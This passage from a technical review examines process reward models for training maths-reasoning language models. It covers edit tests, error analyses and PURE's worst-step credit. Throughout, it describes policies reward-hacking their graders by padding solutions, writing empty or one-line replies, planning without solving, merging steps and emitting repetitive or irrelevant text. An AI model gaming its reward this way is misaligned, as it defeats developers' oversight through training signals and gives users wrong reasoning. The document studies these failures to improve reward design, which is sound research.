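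To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers replaced the gate with a program that had access to the correct verdicts but gave wrong ones at chosen rates. They tested 28 combinations of rates on three tasks, three times each, for a total of 252 training runs. With no errors, the trained robots succeeded in 94.0% of test attempts. Success fell to 21.8% when the gate accepted 30% of unfinished steps, but only to 66.0% when it instead rejected 30% of finished steps.

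If the gate rejects a finished step, the robot stays on that step and can pass at the next check. If it accepts an unfinished step, the robot moves on permanently, with the wrong reward and the wrong information about what to do next. Repeated checks make a false acceptance more likely and a lasting false rejection less likely. At an error rate of 30%, an unfinished step has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three checks, while a finished step has less than a 3% chance of failing all three.

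False alarms could do more harm in guided search than they did to the robots, because a PRM usually scores a step only once, which leaves fewer chances to recover from one. Even with retries, false alarms lowered the robots' success by 28 points within the fixed training budget, so they did more than delay learning.

Results with real gates were less orderly. PRISM tested five vision-language models as gates on two of the tasks, reporting one training run for each. When the task was sweeping an object into a hole, the robot trained with the gate that accepted the most unfinished steps (89.5%) had the highest success rate, 58%. Robots trained with two gates that accepted fewer (69.5% and 74%) never succeeded. With one run each, chance may explain much of this, but which unfinished steps a gate accepts may also matter more than how many.

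## Reward Under Attack: what moves the score, and what training does with it

Several research groups have tested which features of a solution raise its PRM score by editing solutions in controlled ways and measuring how the score changes. A reliable PRM's score should drop sharply when an edit makes the reasoning wrong and barely change when an edit affects only the wording.

### Solutions without their questions

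In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the reward model's input in six ways. They removed the question, swapped it for another one, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also cut the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer.

Removing the question changed a small Skywork PRM's scores the least. Replacing the question's numbers changed them much more, especially on GSM8K, and keeping only the final answer also had a large effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score whether a text is consistent rather than whether the reasoning solves the problem.

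The pens problem suggests why a missing question may matter so little. The steps 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 8 = 40 and 40 ÷ 5 = 8 contain every number in the question, so a PRM can check them without it. If the question is changed to mention seven boxes, the same steps contradict it. A PRM can detect this only by comparing the steps with the question, which is part of checking a solution, so the result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. The researchers also measured only the size of each change in score, not whether the score rose or fell.

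A reward model that relies on consistency would still have a serious weakness with early mistakes, because the steps that follow an error like 4 × 12 = 58 agree with it and use the question's numbers.

Xu and colleagues also had PRMs select answers after the same edits. The table shows average accuracy over four problem sets for two pairs of policy and PRM.

| What the PRM read | Qwen policy, Skywork PRM, best of 16 | Llama policy, RLHFlow PRM, best of 8 |
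|---|---|---|
| No selection by a PRM | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and whole solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Question swapped | 65.4% | 23.2% |

The RLHFlow PRM raised best-of-N accuracy by 8.2 points when it read every step and by 6.0 points without the first half of the steps. A PRM can therefore do well in best-of-N without checking the steps where an early mistake would be. The second half includes the final answer and often repeats earlier results, so the PRM may still use the early steps when it has them. The Skywork PRM kept about half of its gain without the first half, but its full gain was only 2.1 points.

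### An error in the middle of the solution

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) planted errors that later steps carry forward. Llama-3-70B wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench. In half the solutions, it then changed one step near the middle by adding a calculation mistake, reversing an inference or flipping a sign. The researchers told it to make the later steps follow from the mistake, end with a wrong answer and keep the original style. In a manual check of 200 altered solutions, 98% had kept the style. The researchers discarded unusable solutions, which left 4,687.

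They then calculated the correlation between each PRM's score and whether the final answer was right. A correlation of 1 would mean the score separates right from wrong solutions perfectly, and 0 would mean it has no linear relation to correctness. Math-Shepherd's correlation was only 0.381.

If half of the solutions are wrong, and the scores of right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.381 would mean that a randomly chosen right solution outscores a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Qwen PRM's 0.434 corresponds to about 75%, and the RLHFlow PRM's 0.100 to about 56%.

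The PRMs may have caught the planted errors despite these low correlations. Shihab and colleagues scored each solution by averaging its step scores, which dilutes a single low score. Ordinary variation between solutions could easily hide the small difference that remains. The paper doesn't report how the PRMs scored the altered step itself, which would show whether they missed the error or the averaging hid it. The researchers also didn't vary the position of the errors, so the experiment can't show whether early ones are harder to catch.

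### Confident wording, padding and reordering

Shihab and colleagues also made three kinds of edit that should leave a solution's correctness unchanged. In one, they put a phrase such as "clearly", "obviously" or "by definition" before every step. This isolates the effect of tone, whereas PRMBench's confidently worded errors also changed the content. The table shows how much the phrases weakened the correlation between each model's scores and correctness, and how often they raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

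| Model | Original correlation | Drop in correlation | Scores raised by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.011 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.015 | 13.9% |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.020 | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math PRM | 0.395 | 0.010 | 8.1% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | 0.002 | 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B (critic) | 0.340 | 0.006 | not given |

Adding confident phrases had little effect on scores, and Math-Shepherd's average fell by 0.003. The Qwen PRM's scores crossed the 10% threshold most often, but that threshold is relative, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as much as one from 0.70 to 0.84. The figures also combine right and wrong solutions, so they don't show whether confident phrases help wrong steps in particular. Still, these results give little evidence that a policy can raise its score much just by adding words that sound certain.

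Changes to a solution's structure mattered more. Inserting steps that only restated earlier results raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions and lowered its correlation with correctness from 0.434 to 0.345. Reordering steps that didn't depend on each other raised Math-Shepherd's score by more than 10% for 32.8% of solutions and lowered its correlation with correctness from 0.381 to 0.229.

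The effect of padding follows from using the mean. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone inserts m new steps with an average score of s, the mean changes by

m / (k + m) × (s − r).

Suppose a PRM catches the early mistake in the pens problem and scores the three steps 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95, for a mean of 0.67. If the policy pads the solution with three restatements that score 0.95 each, the mean rises to 0.81, and more restatements bring it closer to 0.95. The minimum stays at 0.1 however many it adds. Padding can hide an early mistake that the PRM caught, but only if the aggregation lets high scores offset a low one.

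The reordering results need more caution. Human annotators judged 11.3% of the reordered solutions they checked to be invalid, for example because a step used a quantity before the solution defined it. The researchers removed such cases, but the annotators checked only 500 edited solutions in total, so others probably remain.

### Eight edits to ProcessBench solutions

The first version of *Reward Under Attack*, from 2025, introduced PRM-BiasBench, for which GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit to problems and solutions from ProcessBench. The 2026 version reports the average change in solution score for two PRMs with 7 billion parameters each. A solution's score is its lowest step score for the Qwen PRM and its last step's score for the Skywork PRM.

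| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier text | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter text | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers changed in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | Debatable | −0.07 | −0.20 |

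Changes in wording had almost no effect on either PRM's scores, as should be the case. Altered numbers and false assumptions both strongly affected the Qwen PRM's scores but had less effect on the Skywork PRM's.

Changing the numbers in a problem but not in its solution produces something similar to an early mistake. In one problem, Jeff works 3 miles away and walks there and back five times a week. The edit changes these to 8 miles and seven times, but the solution still begins with 3 miles. Its first step is now wrong, and the later steps build on it with correct arithmetic. The average score drop of 0.85 suggests that the Qwen PRM usually detects this kind of mistake.

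This kind of mistake is easy to notice, though, because comparing a number with the question takes less work than checking a calculation, and a solution may use the outdated numbers several times. The lowest step score doesn't show whether the PRM flagged the first wrong step or a later one. The PRM had also rated the solutions highly to begin with, since an average drop of 0.85 requires an average starting score of at least 0.85.

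The Skywork PRM's score changes little when a solution includes a false assumption, which may be partly reasonable. In the paper's example, a solution about remainders adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and an assumption that later steps never use doesn't change that chance. A PRM that scores the correctness of each step should still penalise the assumption.

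The paper's text and its summary table conflict on how the PRMs score a solution when its question is swapped for another. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably lowers its score, most often by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM's score hardly changes. In the table, the Qwen PRM has the larger average drop, 0.32 against 0.20. The standard deviation for the Skywork PRM is only 0.25, so its most common drop is unlikely to be 0.8. It is therefore unclear which PRM is better at detecting that a solution belongs to another question.

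Reward Under Attack concludes that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". This fits the Skywork PRM better than the Qwen PRM. The Qwen PRM's score falls steeply when someone changes a detail in the question, such as the distance Jeff walks, even though the solution reads just as smoothly as before. In the paper's tests, text optimised to raise the scores of wrong solutions worked well against a small Skywork PRM but had much less effect on the two larger PRMs.

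### Training on AIME problems

A PRM that reacts well to edits isn't necessarily safe to train against. *Reward Under Attack* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2024 AIME problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. One run used a small Skywork PRM, and the other used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

With the Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. Accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%, or about one of the competition's 30 problems. The paper describes the resulting solutions as elaborate but flawed.

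When the policy was trained on the Qwen PRM's score, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write the same sentence for every problem, saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then to stop.

The PRM didn't miss an error in this collapse, because the sentence contains no mathematics to get wrong. A PRM that scores correctness therefore has no basis for rejecting it. Because the reward is the lowest step score, each further step can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so the policy gets the best reward by writing one harmless step. *Stop Summation* (2025) adds that a PRM reading from left to right can't detect, when it scores such a step, that nothing will follow.

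### The rephrasing test

To find out what had raised the Skywork PRM's scores, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which they had not used for training. If better reasoning had raised the scores, changing only the wording should not lower them.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

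Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, so the paper attributes 43% of the gain to style. Rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 in the earlier test, although that test used the larger Skywork PRM. The much bigger drop here suggests that the policy learned wording that the PRM scores higher.

The other 57% of the gain, which the paper calls the "content component", need not reflect better mathematics. Rephrasing leaves a solution's length, number of steps and general approach mostly unchanged, and any of these could raise the score without making the solution more correct. Accuracy on the training problems hardly changed, so the share of the gain unrelated to correctness is probably well above 43%.

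This result is also compatible with the weak effect of words such as "clearly" in EST-PRM. Shihab and colleagues tested a short fixed list of phrases, whereas reinforcement learning can try many combinations of wording and keep those that work. A PRM that withstands the edits researchers think of may still have weaknesses that training exposes.

### When the problems are too hard

The AIME problems were probably too hard for this policy from the start. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal and colleagues trained the same model on checked final answers, and it still solved none of the 2024 AIME problems. With a variant of the training method, it solved only one.

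GRPO compares the solutions in a group with each other, so if all are wrong, it can only favour some wrong solutions over others. Even a PRM that located each first error perfectly would have no right solution to reward. So although the AIME runs show that PRM scores can rise while accuracy stays near zero, they can't show that training on those scores ruins a policy that would otherwise have learned to solve the problems.

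*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base against three PRMs without access to final answers. The policy already had an accuracy of about 53% before training.

| PRM used as the reward | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonFlux-PRM-1.5B | 52.8% | 2.2% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| PURE-PRM-7B | 53.1% | 0.0% |

All three runs collapsed within about 40 training steps. With PURE-PRM-7B, accuracy first rose to 55.2%, so the PRM's scores were useful at least briefly. Evidently, a run can collapse even without hard problems.

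A longer run in *PAPO* (2026) followed a similar course more slowly. Its reward came from a judge that scored reasoning quality against a rubric. Accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps, so the reward would have looked successful if the run had stopped there. The answers then became much longer while accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps as the reward reached its maximum of 1.0. By then, the policy was writing memorised text that scored well but was unrelated to the question.

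The problem was known before most of these PRMs existed. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported that policies could raise their PRM rewards by repeating unnecessary steps.

### PRMs that worked as the only reward

Some policies have improved when trained on PRM scores alone. Gadetsky and colleagues compared two PRMs built on the same language model and trained on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human step labels, and the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model assigned to each possible position of the first error. Both PRMs gave a solution a reward close to its lowest step score.

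Training the Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy against the PRM with human labels collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. The policy began to write empty or very short replies, which still earned a reward of about 0.65. Training against the other PRM ran for all 532 iterations with no sign of reward hacking, and the policy reached 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% after training on checked final answers.

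The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also completed its training against the PRM without labels and reached 73.5%, compared with 70.0% when trained on checked answers. When trained against the PRM with human labels, it reached 74.7% at the last checkpoint before it collapsed. As in *PAPO*, the reward improved the policy before it eventually failed.

On ProcessBench, the PRM without labels located only 44% of first errors on GSM8K and 34% on Omni-MATH. How it scored text that a policy might produce by chance during training, such as an empty reply, seems to have mattered more than the errors it missed. If missed errors alone determined whether training collapses, this PRM should have been easy to exploit.

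Training with it still collapsed after about 100 iterations when the policy was the general model Qwen2.5-7B. The policy then wrote one correct opening step and stopped. Asked for the values of n with |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into its two cases, went no further, and received a reward of 0.99.

To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM in the ordinary way on labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. The policy trained against it no longer wrote empty replies, but put its whole solution into a single long step. They conclude that the pattern of labels, rather than the training method, mainly determines which kind of reward hacking a PRM is prone to.

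PRMs that write out their checking may also give more reliable rewards. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained with such a PRM averaged 41.1% on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems, compared with 38% for training on checked answers. A policy trained with a PRM that judged each step directly averaged 34.0%. The gap between the two PRMs could mean that written checks are harder to exploit or just more accurate.

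How training uses the scores also matters. In the *VeriGate* run that ended at 14.2% on MATH-500, each solution's reward was the product of its step scores from the Qwen PRM. When Agrawal and colleagues instead based each step's reward on its own score and those of the later steps, relative to the other solutions in the group, the policy scored 34.0%. Both runs used the same PRM, so its missed errors alone can't explain the 20-point difference.

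Step rewards can lower accuracy even when there is no PRM to exploit. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of each part of a solution from fresh rollouts and added this to the reward for the final answer. With a small weight on the step rewards, the results were about the same as with final answers alone. With a large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Throughout that run, the step rewards pushed the policy in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of how to raise accuracy, so the researchers ruled out a misdirected reward and suspect that the policy optimised the step rewards too hard.

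### How close this comes to confident wrong reasoning

The policies ended up writing very different things, and most of them didn't need a missed error to get a high score.

| Reward | What the policy came to write | Did it need a missed error? |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM | Elaborate but wrong solutions | Probably, but not necessarily an early one |
| Qwen PRM, lowest step score | One opening sentence | No |
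| PRM trained on human labels | Empty or very short replies | No |
| PRM trained without labels, general Qwen policy | One correct step | No |
| Judge with a rubric | Memorised text unrelated to the question | No, the judge failed to check relevance |

The Skywork run is the closest example of a policy learning confident but wrong reasoning. Its solutions looked like serious attempts and scored well, but almost all were wrong. The researchers didn't mark the first error in these solutions or report how the PRM scored it. With this PRM, they used the last step's score as the reward, so a low score for an early mistake would not have reduced the reward. The high rewards therefore show only that the PRM gave the last steps high scores. It could have either missed or detected the early errors.

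*VeriGate* offers similar evidence from a run that multiplied the step scores, so every step counted. Among the wrong solutions the policy wrote after training against the Qwen PRM, the high-scoring ones tended to have more words and steps than the low-scoring ones. They also overused certain stylistic and structural words. Multiplying step scores normally penalises longer solutions, so a long wrong solution needs a high score at almost every step, including the wrong ones, to score well. Missed errors must therefore have contributed to these high scores.

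Even so, Agrawal and colleagues don't report where the first errors in these solutions were. A wrong solution can get a high product because the PRM missed a mistake at step 2 and then gave high scores to the valid steps built on it, or because it missed a single slip at the end. Only the first case would show the habit of making a confident early mistake and reasoning smoothly from it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to sample solutions throughout training on problems the policy can sometimes solve, mark the first error in each wrong solution, and check whether missed early errors become more common.

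## PURE: rewarding a solution by its worst step

Even when a PRM catches an error, training that combines the step scores badly can still reward it. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues blame much of the reward hacking in PRM training on the usual practice of adding the scores. Their training method, PURE, instead gives credit according to a solution's worst step.

### Summed credit and worst-step credit

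Reinforcement learning usually credits each action with its own reward and the rewards that follow. If r₁ to rₙ are the scores of a solution's steps, the summed credit for step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗrₙ

where γ sets how much later steps count. With γ = 1, as in the examples here, all later steps count fully.

In worst-step credit, w is the position of the lowest score, and

Gₜ = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

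The reasoning behind this rule is that the steps before the worst one led to it, while the steps after it no longer affect the solution's value.

Suppose a six-step solution goes wrong at step 3. PURE's PRM can give negative scores, which mean that it considers a step wrong.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error caught: scores** | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
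| Summed credit | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Worst-step credit | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Error missed: scores** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Summed credit | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Worst-step credit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Even when the PRM gives the wrong step a low score, summing still credits that step with +1.5, because the steps after it score high. Three more steps scoring 0.9 each would raise that credit to +4.2. Under the worst-step rule, the wrong step's credit stays at −0.7 no matter how many high-scoring steps follow.

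When the PRM misses the error, the wrong step gets +0.6, the same as the two correct steps before it. The worst-step rule stops later steps from diluting a low score, but it doesn't help if the PRM never gives the early mistake a low score.

Whether a credit of +0.6 makes the missed error more common depends on the policy's other solutions. The training program subtracts a baseline, which is an average taken from other solutions to the same problem. PURE computes this average by dividing by the maximum length of 8,192 tokens, so the baseline is usually close to zero. If every other solution earns 0.6 on each of its first 400 tokens and nothing afterwards, the baseline is about 0.03. An update that includes the missed error then raises the error's probability. But solutions with higher worst scores are reinforced more strongly, and over many updates those differences determine which steps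 become more common, as in the training formula discussed with PRISM.

PURE implements the rule approximately, by multiplying each score by a weight and then summing as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)]

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the credits for the caught error barely differ from those in the table. For the missed error, the credits become 0.67, 0.64, 0.59, 0.46, 0.15 and 0.02, so the wrong step still gets 0.59. Of the three values compared, T = 0.1 gave the highest average accuracy, 45.6%. Both T = 1 and T = 0.01, which approximates the exact rule most closely, gave 42.8%.

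### A false alarm in the paper's own example

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution, taken from training, that rotates one complex number around another. The first three steps only discuss how to proceed, and the other six do the calculation. Summing assigns credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 to the first three steps and negative credit to the other six. A policy trained on these credits would learn to discuss problems rather than solve them. A softened form of worst-step credit, with T = 1, lowers the probability of every step, and lowers it most for the first step with a negative score.

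The paper describes the steps with negative scores as incorrect, but the printed calculation and the solution's answer, 6 − 5i, are both right. The rotation gives 4 − 2i, and adding the centre, 2 − 3i, gives 6 − 5i. The negative scores therefore look like false alarms.

The worst-step rule is vulnerable to false alarms. If the reward model wrongly marks a step as bad, every step before it gets negative credit, even if those steps are all correct. With summed credit, good scores on other steps could offset the error.

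### What happened in training

The PRM in these experiments was trained on PRM800K and scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, about the same as the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on that data. Cheng and colleagues used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. They rewarded the models with PRM scores alone, final-answer checks alone, or PRM scores plus final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems. All the results in it that involve PRM rewards use worst-step credit.

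| Policy | Before training | PRM scores only | Checked answers only | PRM scores, answers for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had known answers. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The worst-step runs used the same PRM and remained stable for more than 200 steps. This is good evidence that the early collapse was caused by the credit rule rather than by errors the PRM missed.

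Policies trained on PRM scores with worst-step credit also needed about 30% as many training steps as policies trained on answers alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

Rewarding a solution by its worst step didn't prevent reward hacking, however. In one run trained on PRM scores alone, the share of correct answers fell sharply at step 270 while the PRM reward rose. Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in all their runs of this kind and consider it inevitable with current PRMs. The averages in the table come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't include the later collapse.

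The highest average, 53.3%, also depends heavily on one small problem set. On the 40 problems of AMC23, the policy trained with both rewards reached 82.5%, while the policies trained on PRM scores alone or answers alone each reached 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four sets, the three policies averaged 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%.

The mixed reward did better more broadly with Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised MATH-500 accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 76.2% for PRM scores alone. But the five figures that the main results list for PRM scores alone reappear in an appendix as the results of a mixed-reward run, so one of the labels must be wrong.

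### Planning, merging and saying nothing

The policies found three ways to earn PRM rewards without doing the task better. One policy, trained with summed credit, learned to plan without solving. Asked for the value of 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°, it wrote seven steps about rewriting the terms and combining the results, but never did the calculation. The plan is sensible, so a PRM that scores correctness is unlikely to score it low.

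Another policy wrote its whole solution as a single step when the baseline was an average per step, which penalised solutions with more steps. The program separated steps at blank lines, so the policy learned to leave blank lines out.

The paper's example of a merged solution happens to contain an early mistake. A triangle PQR has PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32, and the task is to find the median from Q. The policy places Q at (0, 0), P at (0, 34) and R at (32, 0), which makes QR 32 instead of 34. It then correctly calculates the midpoint of PR and its distance from Q from these coordinates, and answers √545, or about 23.3, instead of 30.

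This is the paper's closest example of confident reasoning from an early mistake. But the PRM gave the merged solution only one score, which Cheng and colleagues don't report, so the example doesn't show that the PRM missed the mistake. Even a low score couldn't have shown that the coordinates were the mistake. A policy can also merge the steps of a correct solution. One of Gadetsky and colleagues' policies learned to do this, and the example they printed was complete and correct.

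The most common result of training on PRM scores alone was a policy that gave empty replies or short phrases such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", which contain no reasoning for the PRM to score incorrectly.

Training failed in a different way when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores in a mixed-reward run. At step 361, long and highly repetitive solutions with right answers began to appear. The answer checker gave them full reward, and training collapsed within five steps. Treating these solutions as wrong helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition measure couldn't detect. The repetition was useless text rather than a reasoning error, and the PRM didn't penalise it either, probably because its training data had no examples of it.

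### Mixing in known answers

Cheng and colleagues recommend using known answers for a tenth of the problems to counter reward hacking, but this didn't work reliably when Gadetsky and colleagues tried it with PURE's code. All three policies still exploited the PRM trained on human labels, and in one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, hacking began earlier with known answers than without them.

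A rough calculation suggests why rewarding right answers on only a few problems may not be enough. This PRM gave empty replies a reward of about 0.65. Suppose it gives ordinary solutions 0.5, and 75% of them are right. If a right answer adds 1 on a tenth of the problems, the average reward for ordinary solutions rises by 0.075 to 0.575, which is still less than the reward for an empty reply.

Another approach is to reduce the weight of the PRM scores during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained AI agents to edit videos, with a judge that rewarded useful behaviour such as inspecting the footage. When the weight on the judge's scores was fixed, the scores kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished task fell. The agents kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a final result, much like the policy that planned without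 solving the problem.

Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The agents then averaged 0.568 on the first three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on the finished task alone, so the step rewards added little to the final score on this schedule.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Training on final answers alone avoids the PRM's errors, but it rewards any faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer. It can therefore reinforce mistakes that cancel out, never affect the result, or are followed by a correct guess. It still works well on the pens problem, where 4 × 12 = 58 normally leads to the wrong answer, 10, which gets no reward. This discourages the early mistake without the answer checker having to find it.

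Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found many solutions that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. Mathematics graduate students checked solutions to 146 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with rewards for final answers. The models gave 117 right answers (80.1%). The reasoning was sound for only 49.6% of these, and for none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

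The annotators were strict and counted a solution as unsound if it contained a guess or a gap in the argument. The study also has no results for the same models before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that the rewards caused the flaws.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how models reach right answers through faulty reasoning. In a "miracle step", the right result suddenly appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. The researchers suspected that the model sometimes recalls the answer from its training data. To test this, they had the model answer without any reasoning and examined its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems where its reasoning was faulty in other ways.

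They then replaced the answer reward with a model that checks the reasoning against a list of criteria for each problem. This model writes an analysis and then gives the whole solution a score from 0 to 10. Training with it reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

The same reward model was also better than a PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, at detecting right answers with faulty reasoning (an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.38). The criteria probably helped, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability may have too, since it wrote the criteria, scored the training examples and judged the final solutions. People who checked its judgements found them fairly accurate and not biased towards the new method, but the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

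Training on answers can also weaken the link between the written reasoning and the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much its answer changed. They tested 40 kinds of puzzle and reasoning task. After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of them, and in 17 another model was less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks like these, even a PRM that found every early mistake might be correcting text that the policy hardly uses.

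### Step rewards without a PRM

Step rewards can make reasoning less coherent even when they don't come from a learned PRM. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. They measured accuracy on the full test set and checked the reasoning on 45 questions for contradictions, invalid operations and unsupported jumps.

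| Reward | Right answers | Share of solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1% | 0.56 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 |
| Final answers only | 53.8% | 0.40 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answers | 61.1% | 0.60 |

The policy trained on steps alone gave the most correct answers but had the least valid reasoning. Its solutions were long and often contradicted themselves, probably because the reward counted matching steps without checking how they fitted together. Giving the final answer a tenth of the weight brought the share of valid solutions to 0.60 and lowered accuracy by less than three points. In PURE, by contrast, a tenth of the problems had a known answer, and the final answer counted fully on those.

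The validity figures are imprecise because each comes from 45 questions and a single training run. The scores of 0.22, 0.56 and 0.60 correspond to 10, 25 and 27 valid solutions. The drop after training on steps alone is large enough to take seriously, but the two-question difference between the mixed reward and the untrained model is not. More weight on the final answer didn't always improve accuracy. With 90% on answers and 10% on steps, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with answers alone.

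### What large training runs use

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 tried PRMs early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons they gave in 2025: a single step in general reasoning is hard to define and hard to check, and a reward from a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires retraining. The developers instead used rules to check the answers to reasoning problems. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) attributes the popularity of this approach to its low cost and clear standards. Using PRMs in reinforcement learning was still an open problem in 2026, according to Jia and colleagues.

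Answer checking doesn't work for proofs, which may have no final answer to compare, so DeepSeek returned to a learned judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, writes an analysis of its problems and then gives one score, rather than a score for each step. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. As with PURE's worst-step rule, many good steps can't compensate for one fatal error. But the verifier can read the later steps before it judges an early one.

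The verifier learned to match scores from mathematical experts, so it could give a flawed proof the right score while describing a flaw that wasn't there. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the problems described in each of the verifier's analyses were real and justified the score. Adding this check to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without lowering the accuracy of the scores.

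The verifier then supplied rewards for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and 24% of its reward depended on how accurate and well justified this assessment was. The model could therefore get a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for claiming that the flawed proof was correct.

The researchers also retrained the verifier as the proofs improved. The DeepSeek-R1 team had counted this extra work against PRMs. To label new proofs, the researchers ran many analyses of each one and checked the problems found. This process entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds.

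Repeated checking helps with errors that a verifier misses by chance. If each analysis has an independent 30% chance of catching an early mistake, 64 analyses will almost certainly catch it. But if the verifier never detects that kind of mistake, all 64 will miss it. The finished system used up to 64 analyses per proof and many rounds of revision, and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts checked those proofs, so the result is strong evidence that the whole method works, but it doesn't show how often the verifier misses errors.

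*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends written judgements to other tasks that are hard to check. Rules and test cases still provide the rewards where possible. For the remaining tasks, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output only a number with one that evaluates each response against a set of criteria. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning jointly trains it to respond and to evaluate responses.

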